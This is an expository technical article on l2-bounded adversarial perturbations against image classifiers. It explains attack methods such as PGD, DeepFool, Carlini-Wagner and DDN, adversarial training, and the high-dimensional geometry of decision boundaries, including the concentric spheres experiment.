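# l2-Bounded Adversarial Perturbations as a Threat Model and a Probe of Classifier Geometry

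## What an l2-bounded perturbation is, and how large the usual budgets are

An l2-bounded adversarial perturbation is a change to a classifier's input, limited in Euclidean length and chosen to make the classifier err. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes and are now mostly neural networks. Researchers use the length limit to state what an attacker may do to a picture, so that a claim that a classifier resists attack has a definite meaning. They also use it to study the classifier itself, by asking how far a picture lies from the nearest input with a different predicted class, and which changes lead there.

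### Images, classifiers and attackers

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. With each number scaled to between 0 and 1, the image is a point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, and all possible images of that size form a box with sides of length 1. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has images of this size. ImageNet photographs, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, have d = 150,528, and MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits have d = 784.

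The classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its predictions divide the box into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A perturbation δ is a vector added to x. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call x + δ an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε of a natural input and is misclassified. This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class. If the true class does change, a changed prediction may be correct.

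The distance limit is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want any error at all, or one particular wrong class (a "targeted" attack). The usual "white-box" assumption is that the attacker has the network and all its weights. Carlini and colleagues take this from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy has the algorithm and lacks only the key. They also insist that claims about a defence are not falsifiable without a threat model, and that attackers must keep to that threat model too. If a defender claims robustness to l2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack with l-infinity norm below 0.1 may reveal something useful about the defence, but it does not refute the claim.

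### Three ways to measure a change

The l1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary length. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. If an attacker changes 100 colour values by 0.05 each, the l1 norm of the change is 5, the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.05. If the attacker instead changes one value by 0.5, all three norms equal 0.5.

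The perturbations with norm at most ε form a ball, though only the l2 ball is round. In two dimensions the l1 ball is a diamond with its points on the axes, the l2 ball is a disc, and the l-infinity ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. In d dimensions the l-infinity ball is a cube with 2^d corners, and at each corner every colour value changes by exactly ε, up or down. Attacks tend to produce perturbations that match these shapes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a progression from sparse perturbations under l1 to dense ones under l-infinity, with l2 in between.

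A simple inequality connects the two norms that matter most here:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The left half holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest entry, and the right half holds because none of the d squares is larger than that one. The l2 norm equals the l-infinity norm when only one value changes, and it is √d times the l-infinity norm when every value changes by the same amount. Since √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, readers need to know the norm and the image size to interpret a budget such as ε = 0.5.

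### Whether an error exists, and how near it is

Cinà and colleagues divide attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which search for any error-causing perturbation within a budget ε under the chosen norm, and minimum-norm attacks, which search for the shortest error-causing perturbation. A fixed-budget attack yields robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under that attack and budget. A minimum-norm attack yields a length for each image, and researchers usually summarize these lengths by their mean or median.

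If we know the length of the minimal perturbation for every test image, we can compute robust accuracy at any ε. It is the share of images that the classifier gets right without a perturbation and whose minimal perturbation is longer than ε. The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations by the area under such curves, so that the comparison would not depend on the choice of a single ε.

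Neither question can be answered exactly in practice. Computing exact robust accuracy for a ball in any of these norms is NP-hard (no known method does it in reasonable time as the problem grows), even for a network with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the length of the shortest perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

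### From the first attacks to projected gradient descent

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their minimum-norm attack looked for the δ with the smallest l2 norm that made the network assign x + δ to a chosen wrong class while every colour value stayed between 0 and 1. Because the exact problem is hard, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of δ and the network's loss for the wrong class (the loss is the quantity that training reduces), and searched over the relative weight. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Battista Biggio and coauthors with independently finding the weakness in support vector machines and neural networks, as a question of security.

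The adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues found were tiny. They reported the l2 norm divided by √d, which is the root-mean-square change per value. For the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7/255. At 224 by 224 pixels, that is an l2 norm of about 2.5. On MNIST, the averages for six models ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or 1.6 to 3.9 in l2 norm, and the largest was for a linear classifier with extreme regularization. Random noise did far less harm. Digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, roughly sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes, were hardly readable to a person but were still classified correctly 51% of the time.

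Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, switched to the l-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. An 8-bit image file discards differences below 1/255 in each colour value, so they argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, even if every value changes at once. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It takes one step and does not search for the shortest perturbation; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits.

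They also explained why such small changes suffice. In a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. If the l2 norm of the whole perturbation is limited to ε instead, the most effective perturbation points along the weight vector, and it changes the score by εm√n when all the weights have magnitude m. The change grows more slowly with n in this case because the l2 ball excludes the far corners of the cube of perturbations that the per-input limit allows.

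Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times and keeps the result inside the ball. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current point x + δ, and α the step size. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set out the versions side by side. For l2:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, then δ ← ε · δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂)

The attack steps a distance α along the gradient and, if δ has become longer than ε, shrinks it back to length ε without changing its direction. For l-infinity:

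δ ← δ + α · sign(g), then clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε

The l2 and l-infinity steps each raise the loss fastest among all steps of norm α, as measured in their own norm. An l2 step changes each value in proportion to its effect on the loss, so most of the change falls on the few values that matter most. An l-infinity step changes every value with a nonzero gradient by the same α, including those with almost no effect, because changing them does not increase the norm. An attack on images must also keep x + δ within the range of valid colour values.

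PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss, even when another perturbation in the ball would give a higher loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how much this matters by restarting l-infinity PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were closely clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack with access only to gradients would seldom do much better. The experiment cannot rule out rare maxima that PGD misses, and a badly chosen step size can make a classifier look more robust than it is. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that minimizes the perturbation's norm, and an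 attack that uses no gradients.

### Adversarial training

The standard empirical defence is to train on the attacker's images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this update under smoothness conditions, because the gradient of a maximum is then the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the method is supported more by its empirical results than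 by the theorem. Brau and colleagues point out that, since the attack may miss the worst perturbation, training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss and therefore provides no guarantee.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean images and images perturbed by a one-step attack, which cut a network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets such networks overfit to the one-step images and showed no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD worked better but lowered clean accuracy. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD was 45.8%. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. Maini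 and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against l2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5 and reported 90.2% clean accuracy and 61.6% robust accuracy against l2 attacks at the same budget. The two budgets do not describe equally severe attacks, so the higher robust accuracy does not show that l2 robustness is easier to achieve.

### The usual budgets in numbers

RobustBench sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity, and the ImageNet budget at 4/255 in l-infinity. A common l2 budget for training robust ImageNet classifiers is 3. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues used 2 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity.

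| Dataset | d | l2 budget | If spread evenly, change per value | l-infinity budget | Greatest l2 norm within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2 | 18.2/255 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | 2.0/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

An l2 budget of 0.5 moves each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 of the 255 steps if the attacker spreads it evenly, much less than the 8 steps the l-infinity budget allows. The attacker can also put the whole budget into one value, which then moves by about 127 steps, half the full range. More generally, the attacker can move k values by 0.5/√k each, which comes to 8/255 at k = 254, about 8% of the values in the image. An attacker who changes fewer values than that can move each of them by more than the l-infinity budget allows.

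Neither of the two CIFAR-10 balls contains the other. The l2 ball extends beyond the l-infinity cube along the axes, where a few values change a lot, and the cube's corners are at an l2 distance of 1.74 from the center, more than three times the l2 budget. An l2 ball would need a radius of at least 1.74 to contain the cube, and at most 0.031 to fit inside it.

The ImageNet budget of 3 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but spread evenly it allows a slightly smaller change per value, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. If the change is concentrated, the same budget is enough to turn three pixels from black to white. It is also enough to change about 36,600 values, a quarter of the image, by 4/255 each.

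A budget can also be so large that it tests nothing. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. Every CIFAR-10 image lies within an l2 distance of 27.7 from that grey picture, so the usual budget is less than a fiftieth of the distance at which all classification must fail.

### A threat model and a probe

How large ε should be depends on the purpose of the bound. In a threat model, ε must be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, and Croce and colleagues say they chose their thresholds from the literature with this in mind. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but justify them as precise enough for testing defences. They also give two reasons to study worst-case perturbations that don't depend on an attacker. First, if a system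 fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. Second, people and classifiers with similar clean accuracy can differ enormously in which perturbations mislead them, which suggests that their decision processes differ.

The l2 norm suits this second kind of work because it treats all directions in image space alike and follows ordinary Euclidean geometry. The DeepFool attack, for example, relies on the fact that the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. The true label also need not stay fixed in this work, so a researcher can raise ε until the image visibly changes and use the altered image as evidence of which patterns move the classifier's scores.

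## Measuring the distance from an image to the decision boundary

A short formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary of a linear classifier. Deep networks have no such formula, so most methods treat the boundary near the image as flat, apply the linear formula, and correct the answer step by step.

### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes f(x) by w·δ, so x + δ lies on the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). The distance from x to the boundary is the l2 norm of the shortest such δ.

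The dual norm of w is the largest change in score that a perturbation of norm 1 can produce. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm. A perturbation of norm r can change the score by at most r times the dual norm, and the best choice of δ achieves exactly that. Therefore, leaving aside the limits on colour values:

distance from x to the boundary = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

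Under the l2 norm, the shortest change is δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂². It runs parallel to w, which is perpendicular to the boundary, because any component along the boundary would add length without changing the score. Under the l-infinity norm, an attacker who moves one value by r can move all the others by r without increasing the norm. The shortest change is then δ = −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁, which moves every value with a nonzero weight by the same amount.

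Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), so that f(x) = w·x + b = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The l2 norm of w is 5, so the l2 distance from x to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The shortest change in this norm is (−2.4, −3.2), which is perpendicular to the boundary and takes x to (0.6, 0.8). The l1 norm of w is 7, so the l-infinity distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. The shortest change in this norm is −(20/7) sign(w) = (−20/7, −20/7), which takes x to (1/7, 8/7). The score is zero at both end points. Each change is longer than necessary in the other norm, since the first has an l-infinity norm of 3.2, above the minimum of 2.86, and the second has an l2 norm of about 4.04, above the minimum of 4.

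The ratio of the l2 distance to the l-infinity distance is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 7/5 here. In d dimensions, this ratio is 1 if w has a single nonzero entry and √d if all entries have the same magnitude.

### DeepFool

A linear classifier with several classes has a score f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k for each class k. The inputs it assigns to class c form a polyhedron, and each face separates c from one rival. The l2 distance from x to the boundary with rival k is

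|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂

and the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these values. The nearest rival need not be the class with the second-highest score. If one rival trails by 2 and its weight difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 2. Another rival that trails by 3, with a weight difference of length 3, is only at distance 1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this calculation into an attack on any classifier whose scores have gradients:

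1. At the current image, compute every class's score and the gradient of that score with respect to the image.
2. For each rival class, divide the gap in scores by the l2 norm of the difference in gradients. If the scores were linear, this would be the distance to that rival's boundary.
3. Pick the rival with the smallest value. Move the image along the difference in gradients, by exactly that distance.
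4. If the predicted class is still the original one, return to step 1 from the new image. Otherwise stop and add up the steps.

The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, so the attack multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. The l-infinity version divides by the l1 norm in step 2 and moves along a sign vector in step 3.

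Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the l2 norm of each perturbation as a percentage of the image's l2 norm. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% for Network in Network, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. On the CIFAR-10 network, Szegedy and colleagues' attack averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds. The fast gradient sign method averaged 12% and 4.7% on the two networks, but the comparison is unfair to the sign method because it is an l-infinity attack and they ran it with a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images.

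DeepFool is a greedy algorithm that stops at the first boundary crossing it reaches, without looking for a nearer one. Its inventors acknowledged that it might miss the minimal perturbation but believed it came close. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) offers some support for the linear approximation. It measures the distance to the boundary along the direction given by the gradients at the original image, and this often agrees well with the distance to the closest boundary point found by a fuller search.

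### Carlini-Wagner and DDN

The l2 attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* puts distance and misclassification into a single objective. For a target class t, it looks for the image x̃ that minimizes

‖x̃ − x‖₂² + C · max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x̃) − Z_t(x̃), −κ )

Here Z_i is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to a probability. The second term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score. With κ = 0, this term stops falling once the two scores are equal, and the attack can then lower the objective only by shortening the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack seek a lead of κ over the highest other score, which lengthens the perturbation but makes the network more confident in its error. The attack keeps every colour value between 0 and 1 by writing x̃ = ½(tanh(u)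 + 1) and searching over u, which can take any value.

The weight C is hard to choose because the image never crosses the boundary if C is too small, and the perturbation is longer than necessary if C is too large. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best C for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. The full attack therefore tries nine values of C for each image, with up to 10,000 steps each.

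Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), does not use C. It constrains the perturbation to a length ε, which starts at 1 and changes at each iteration. Each iteration begins with a step along the gradient of the loss, with a preset step length that shrinks from 1 to 0.01 over the run. The attack then reduces ε by 5% if the current image already fools the network and increases it by 5% otherwise. Finally, it rescales the perturbation to length ε and clips the colour values to the valid range. This separates the choice of direction, which uses the gradient, from the choice of length, which depends only on whether the current image fools the network. Near the boundary, ε alternately shrinks and grows, and each pair of changes multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, which refines the search. The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it found.

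Rony and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same networks, with 1,000 images from each dataset. These are the median l2 distances, in which a failed attack counts as the distance to a uniform grey picture:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 2.29 | 0.150 | 0.266 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.41 | 0.145 | 0.398 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.43 | 0.132 | 0.319 |

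A different attack has the lowest figure in each column. DeepFool's MNIST figure is high partly because it fooled the network on only 75.4% of the images. Carlini-Wagner took over 35 hours to run on the ImageNet images, while DDN with 1,000 steps took under two.

Each figure is an upper bound on the true median, since an attack may miss a nearer error. A lower bound requires a proof that no error exists within some distance. Lipschitz networks provide such a proof through their architecture.

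The size of the error matters most when comparing networks, because an attack may overestimate the distance by different amounts for different networks. Rony and colleagues tested two adversarially trained MNIST networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one trained on DDN perturbations. Under DeepFool alone, at an l2 budget of 1.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 93.1% and the second 92.7%. When they instead used the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image, the figures fell to 67.3% and 87.2%, which put the second network ahead by about 20 points.

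### Random directions

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that networks tolerate random noise much larger than the adversarial perturbations that fool them. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derived the size of this gap from the geometry of a nearly flat decision boundary.

Suppose a flat boundary lies at l2 distance r from an image. The shortest route is perpendicular to it. If we travel a distance t in some other direction v, a vector of length 1, we get closer to the boundary only by t times the component of v along the perpendicular. The squares of the d components of v sum to 1, so for a random v a typical component has size 1/√d. To cover the distance r, we must therefore travel about r√d. (The median is about 1.5 times that, if we may go either way along v.)

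For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. If an image is 0.13 from the boundary, roughly the median distance that DDN found, random noise must have an l2 norm of about 7 to change the predicted class. Noise that large typically changes each colour value by 33/255, which is easy to see.

An attacker who can search freely, but only among combinations of m random directions, falls between these extremes. The unit vector perpendicular to the boundary has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto the space those directions span, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length about r√(d/m). When m is 1% of d, that is only ten times the minimum, so a mostly random perturbation can be small enough to escape notice.

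The argument holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over the whole distance travelled. A sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R) at a sideways distance t. At t = r√(d/m), this departure is r²d/(2Rm), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/(2m). Fawzi and colleagues define R by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides and taking the smallest radius anywhere along it. Their theorem requires R to be at least 5d/m times r, and more when m is small. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, R would have to exceed 15,000 times the distance to the boundary.

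They tested the prediction on two small LeNet classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random m-dimensional subspace, searched it for the shortest adversarial perturbation with a method similar to DeepFool, and divided that perturbation's length by the minimal perturbation's length times √(d/m). A ratio of 1 would match the theory exactly. For m between d/100 and d/4, the average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. The ratios varied most for MNIST at m = d/100, where the subspace had only about eight dimensions and the standard deviation was 0.34. Both lengths in each ratio are upper bounds, so the test compares estimates rather than exact distances, but the agreement holds across networks of very different sizes.

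In one demonstration, the subspace consisted of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and scales, with d/m = 228. Adding a faint combination of these words to an image made a network classify it as a pineapple, although the altered image looked the same as the original.

### Curved directions and universal perturbations

R is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted flat slices through the boundary, each containing the minimal perturbation and one random direction. They saw little bending except where the boundaries with two different classes met. But such slices would usually miss a small number of sharply curved directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that, near natural images, the boundary is flat in most directions and significantly curved in very few, and that different images share the curved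 ones. The √(d/m) rule can still hold in practice, because a random subspace of modest dimension has little overlap with these few curved directions. However, the theorem's condition on R covers every direction, so these networks may not satisfy it.

The shared directions help to explain universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the predicted class of most images, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new δ for each image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations.

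If the boundaries are flat and their perpendiculars at many different images all lie close to a subspace of dimension m, then a random vector in that subspace can move most images across the boundary. The vector needs a length of order √m times the distance to the boundary, and we must be free to either add or subtract it. This estimate works well for a linear classifier with L classes, because the perpendiculars are differences between weight vectors and span only L − 1 dimensions. In deep networks the perpendiculars typically span more dimensions than there are classes, and the predicted length is too large to explain the small perturbations that attacks find.

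The other explanation is the boundary's curvature. If the boundary bends around an image, so that the surrounding class region fits inside a ball, a sideways move leaves the region much sooner than it would with a flat boundary. If the boundary bends around most images in the same directions, one sideways move can take most of them across. With the distance to the boundary set to 1 and the radius of the ball to 1/κ, this universal perturbation needs a length of about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, where m is now the number of shared curved directions, so the required length decreases as the curvature κ increases.

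To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and coauthors took 100 training images and a LeNet classifier for CIFAR-10. At the boundary point nearest each image, they computed the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. On validation images, the boundary curved the same way along most of these directions. They then drew random vectors from the subspace those directions span and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool most images. When the subspace was low-dimensional, these vectors changed the predictions for nearly 85% of the validation images, about as many as an earlier search algorithm that needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from the subspace of perpendiculars did worse, which favours the curvature explanation. By the √d rule, a fifth of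 the norm of random noise is still about eleven times the minimal perturbation, so an attacker who uses one δ on every image needs a considerably longer perturbation than one who computes a separate δ for each.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found small angles between the directions in which LeNet's decision boundary curves most and those for Network in Network, which would explain why a universal perturbation computed for one network often fools another. The subspace spanned by these directions contains many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, so retraining a network on some of them leaves others that still fool it.

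*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) connects the same geometry to ordinary classification. The class scores barely change over a wide range of magnitudes along the flat directions, but the predicted class depends strongly on the image's component along the highly curved directions. The paper concludes that networks use the curved directions as features of particular classes. On this reading, universal perturbations work because they alter those features.

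A class can occupy a more complicated region than a simple flat-sided one even if its boundary is locally flat in most directions. In one trained network, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* examined the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified test images of ships. 11% of these lines left the ship class, but every pair of ships was still connected by a chain of the lines that stayed inside it.

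### The volume of the decision boundary

Distances to the decision boundary can also be used to estimate its area. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) start from Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula for the volume of a tube around a surface. For small ε, the points within l2 distance ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times its area. They call the boundary's area "decision boundary volume" because the boundary has d − 1 dimensions. They draw 100,000 random points from a chosen region, attack each with budget ε, and measure the share whose predicted class changes. That share is proportional to the volume of the tube inside the region, but it is an underestimate if the attack fails on some points within ε of the boundary.

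They applied the method to fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images). They varied the rate of dropout, a technique that disables random units during training, and trained ten networks at each rate. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images reached a local minimum at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume around boundary points between images of different classes generally rose with dropout, even where accuracy was still improving. For fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the dataset and the training algorithm. In their abstract, they describe volume as "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" for convolutional networks, a stronger claim than these results support.

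Weyl's formula requires l2 distances, but the paper measures l-infinity distances using the fast gradient sign method, chosen for its speed. It justifies the substitution with a theorem that, for a randomly oriented flat boundary in high dimensions, the ratio of l2 to l-infinity distance is almost always close to a constant. If the same constant holds for networks, switching norms only rescales the results.

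The theorem gives the constant as √(2/π), or about 0.80. That cannot be right, because a vector's l2 norm is never smaller than its l-infinity norm, so the ratio of l2 to l-infinity distance is at least 1. The proof sets every entry of x to 1/√d but takes its l-infinity norm to be 1 instead of 1/√d. Correcting this gives a constant of √(2d/π), or about 44 for CIFAR-10. This agrees with the distance formula for a flat boundary, since ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is close to √(2d/π) when the entries of w are independent draws from a normal distribution. At d = 3,072, the standard deviation of this ratio is only about 0.2, so the two distances are still nearly proportional for random boundaries.

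If w is sparse, with k entries of equal magnitude and the rest zero, the ratio is instead √k, whatever the dimension of the image. The table applies the formula to a CIFAR-10 image at an l2 distance of 0.13 from a flat boundary.

| Entries of w (d = 3,072) | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| One nonzero | 1 | 0.13 |
| 100 nonzero, normally distributed | 8.0 | 0.016 |
| 100 nonzero, equal magnitude | 10 | 0.013 |
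| All normally distributed | 44 | 0.0029 |
| All of equal magnitude | 55 | 0.0023 |

The l-infinity distance varies by a factor of 55 while the l2 distance stays fixed. Burfitt and colleagues used ε = 0.003 around the training images for their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. At that ε, the image would count as near the boundary in the last two rows and far from it in the first three.

The points within l-infinity distance ε of a flat patch of the decision boundary form a slab whose l2 thickness is 2ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is a vector perpendicular to the patch. An l-infinity attack therefore measures the area of the boundary with each patch weighted by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The measured volume grows if the boundary has more area or if its perpendiculars spread over more pixels.

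To extend the theorem to trained networks, Burfitt and colleagues cite evidence that boundaries near data are flat in almost all directions. Flatness makes the linear formula a good approximation, but the constant ratio also depends on the perpendicular to the boundary pointing in a random direction. In the 2017 analysis of universal perturbations, perpendiculars from different images clustered near a common subspace, so their directions were not random. The ratio could still be nearly constant if all those perpendiculars spread over the pixels to a similar degree. An easy check is to compute ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ from the gradients at boundary points of each trained network. If the ratio shifts with the dropout rate, some of the reported change in volume comes from the choice of norm.

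## The concentric spheres experiment and the geometry of high dimensions

Ordinary image classifiers get most test images right, yet attacks find misclassified inputs very close to almost every one of those images. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that high-dimensional geometry might cause this without any special flaw in the network. They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres.

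### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The points in one class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 centered at the origin of a 500-dimensional space, and those in the other class over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. Comparing a point's l2 norm with a threshold between 1 and 1.3 is enough to classify every point correctly.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original norm after every step. A point that stays on its sphere keeps its true class, so if the attack changes a correct prediction, the new prediction is wrong. The attack found such errors at an average l2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere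 were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors.

The 0.18 is the distance to the nearest misclassified point that belongs to the dataset, and a perfect classifier has no such point. A minimal perturbation in the usual sense may leave the sphere, so even a perfect classifier with its threshold at a radius of 1.15 changes its prediction 0.15 away from every inner point.

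A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. The "quadratic network" squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the squares. After a rotation of the axes, its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's depend on the weights. The network predicts the outer sphere when the score is positive. It is perfect if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, the squared coordinates average 1/500, so the sum is close to the average α and the errors in individual coefficients cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, and there the cancellation fails.

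The quadratic network learned 500 correct coefficients with unlimited training data, but mostly wrong ones with a million training points. The paper gives two sets of figures for the million-point case: 325 wrong coefficients with an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, and 394 wrong coefficients with a rate of 10⁻¹¹. At either rate, random testing would almost certainly miss the fault.

### Why rare errors are close to everything

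Among all shapes in the plane with a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter, so it gains the least area when we widen each shape by a thin band. Such results are called isoperimetric inequalities. On the surface of a sphere, the set that gains the least area is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. If a classifier on the sphere must make some errors, those errors are therefore farthest from the other points when they form a cap.

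In high dimensions, even a cap grows very fast. If we enlarge half of a sphere of radius 1 to include every point within 0.2 of it along the surface, the enlarged set covers 60% of the sphere in three dimensions. In 500 dimensions, it covers more than 99.99%, according to a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* This effect is called concentration of measure.

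The reason is the small size of each coordinate: like the components of a random direction, the coordinates of a random point are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a cap that holds 1% of the sphere starts at a height of 2.33/√d, which is 0.10 at d = 500. Most points have a height near zero and are therefore only about 0.10 from the cap. For a general error rate μ, the largest possible average distance to the nearest error is approximately

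Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance is at most of this order for any classifier that correctly classifies at least half of the inner sphere, regardless of its architecture or training. To double the distance from 0.10, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

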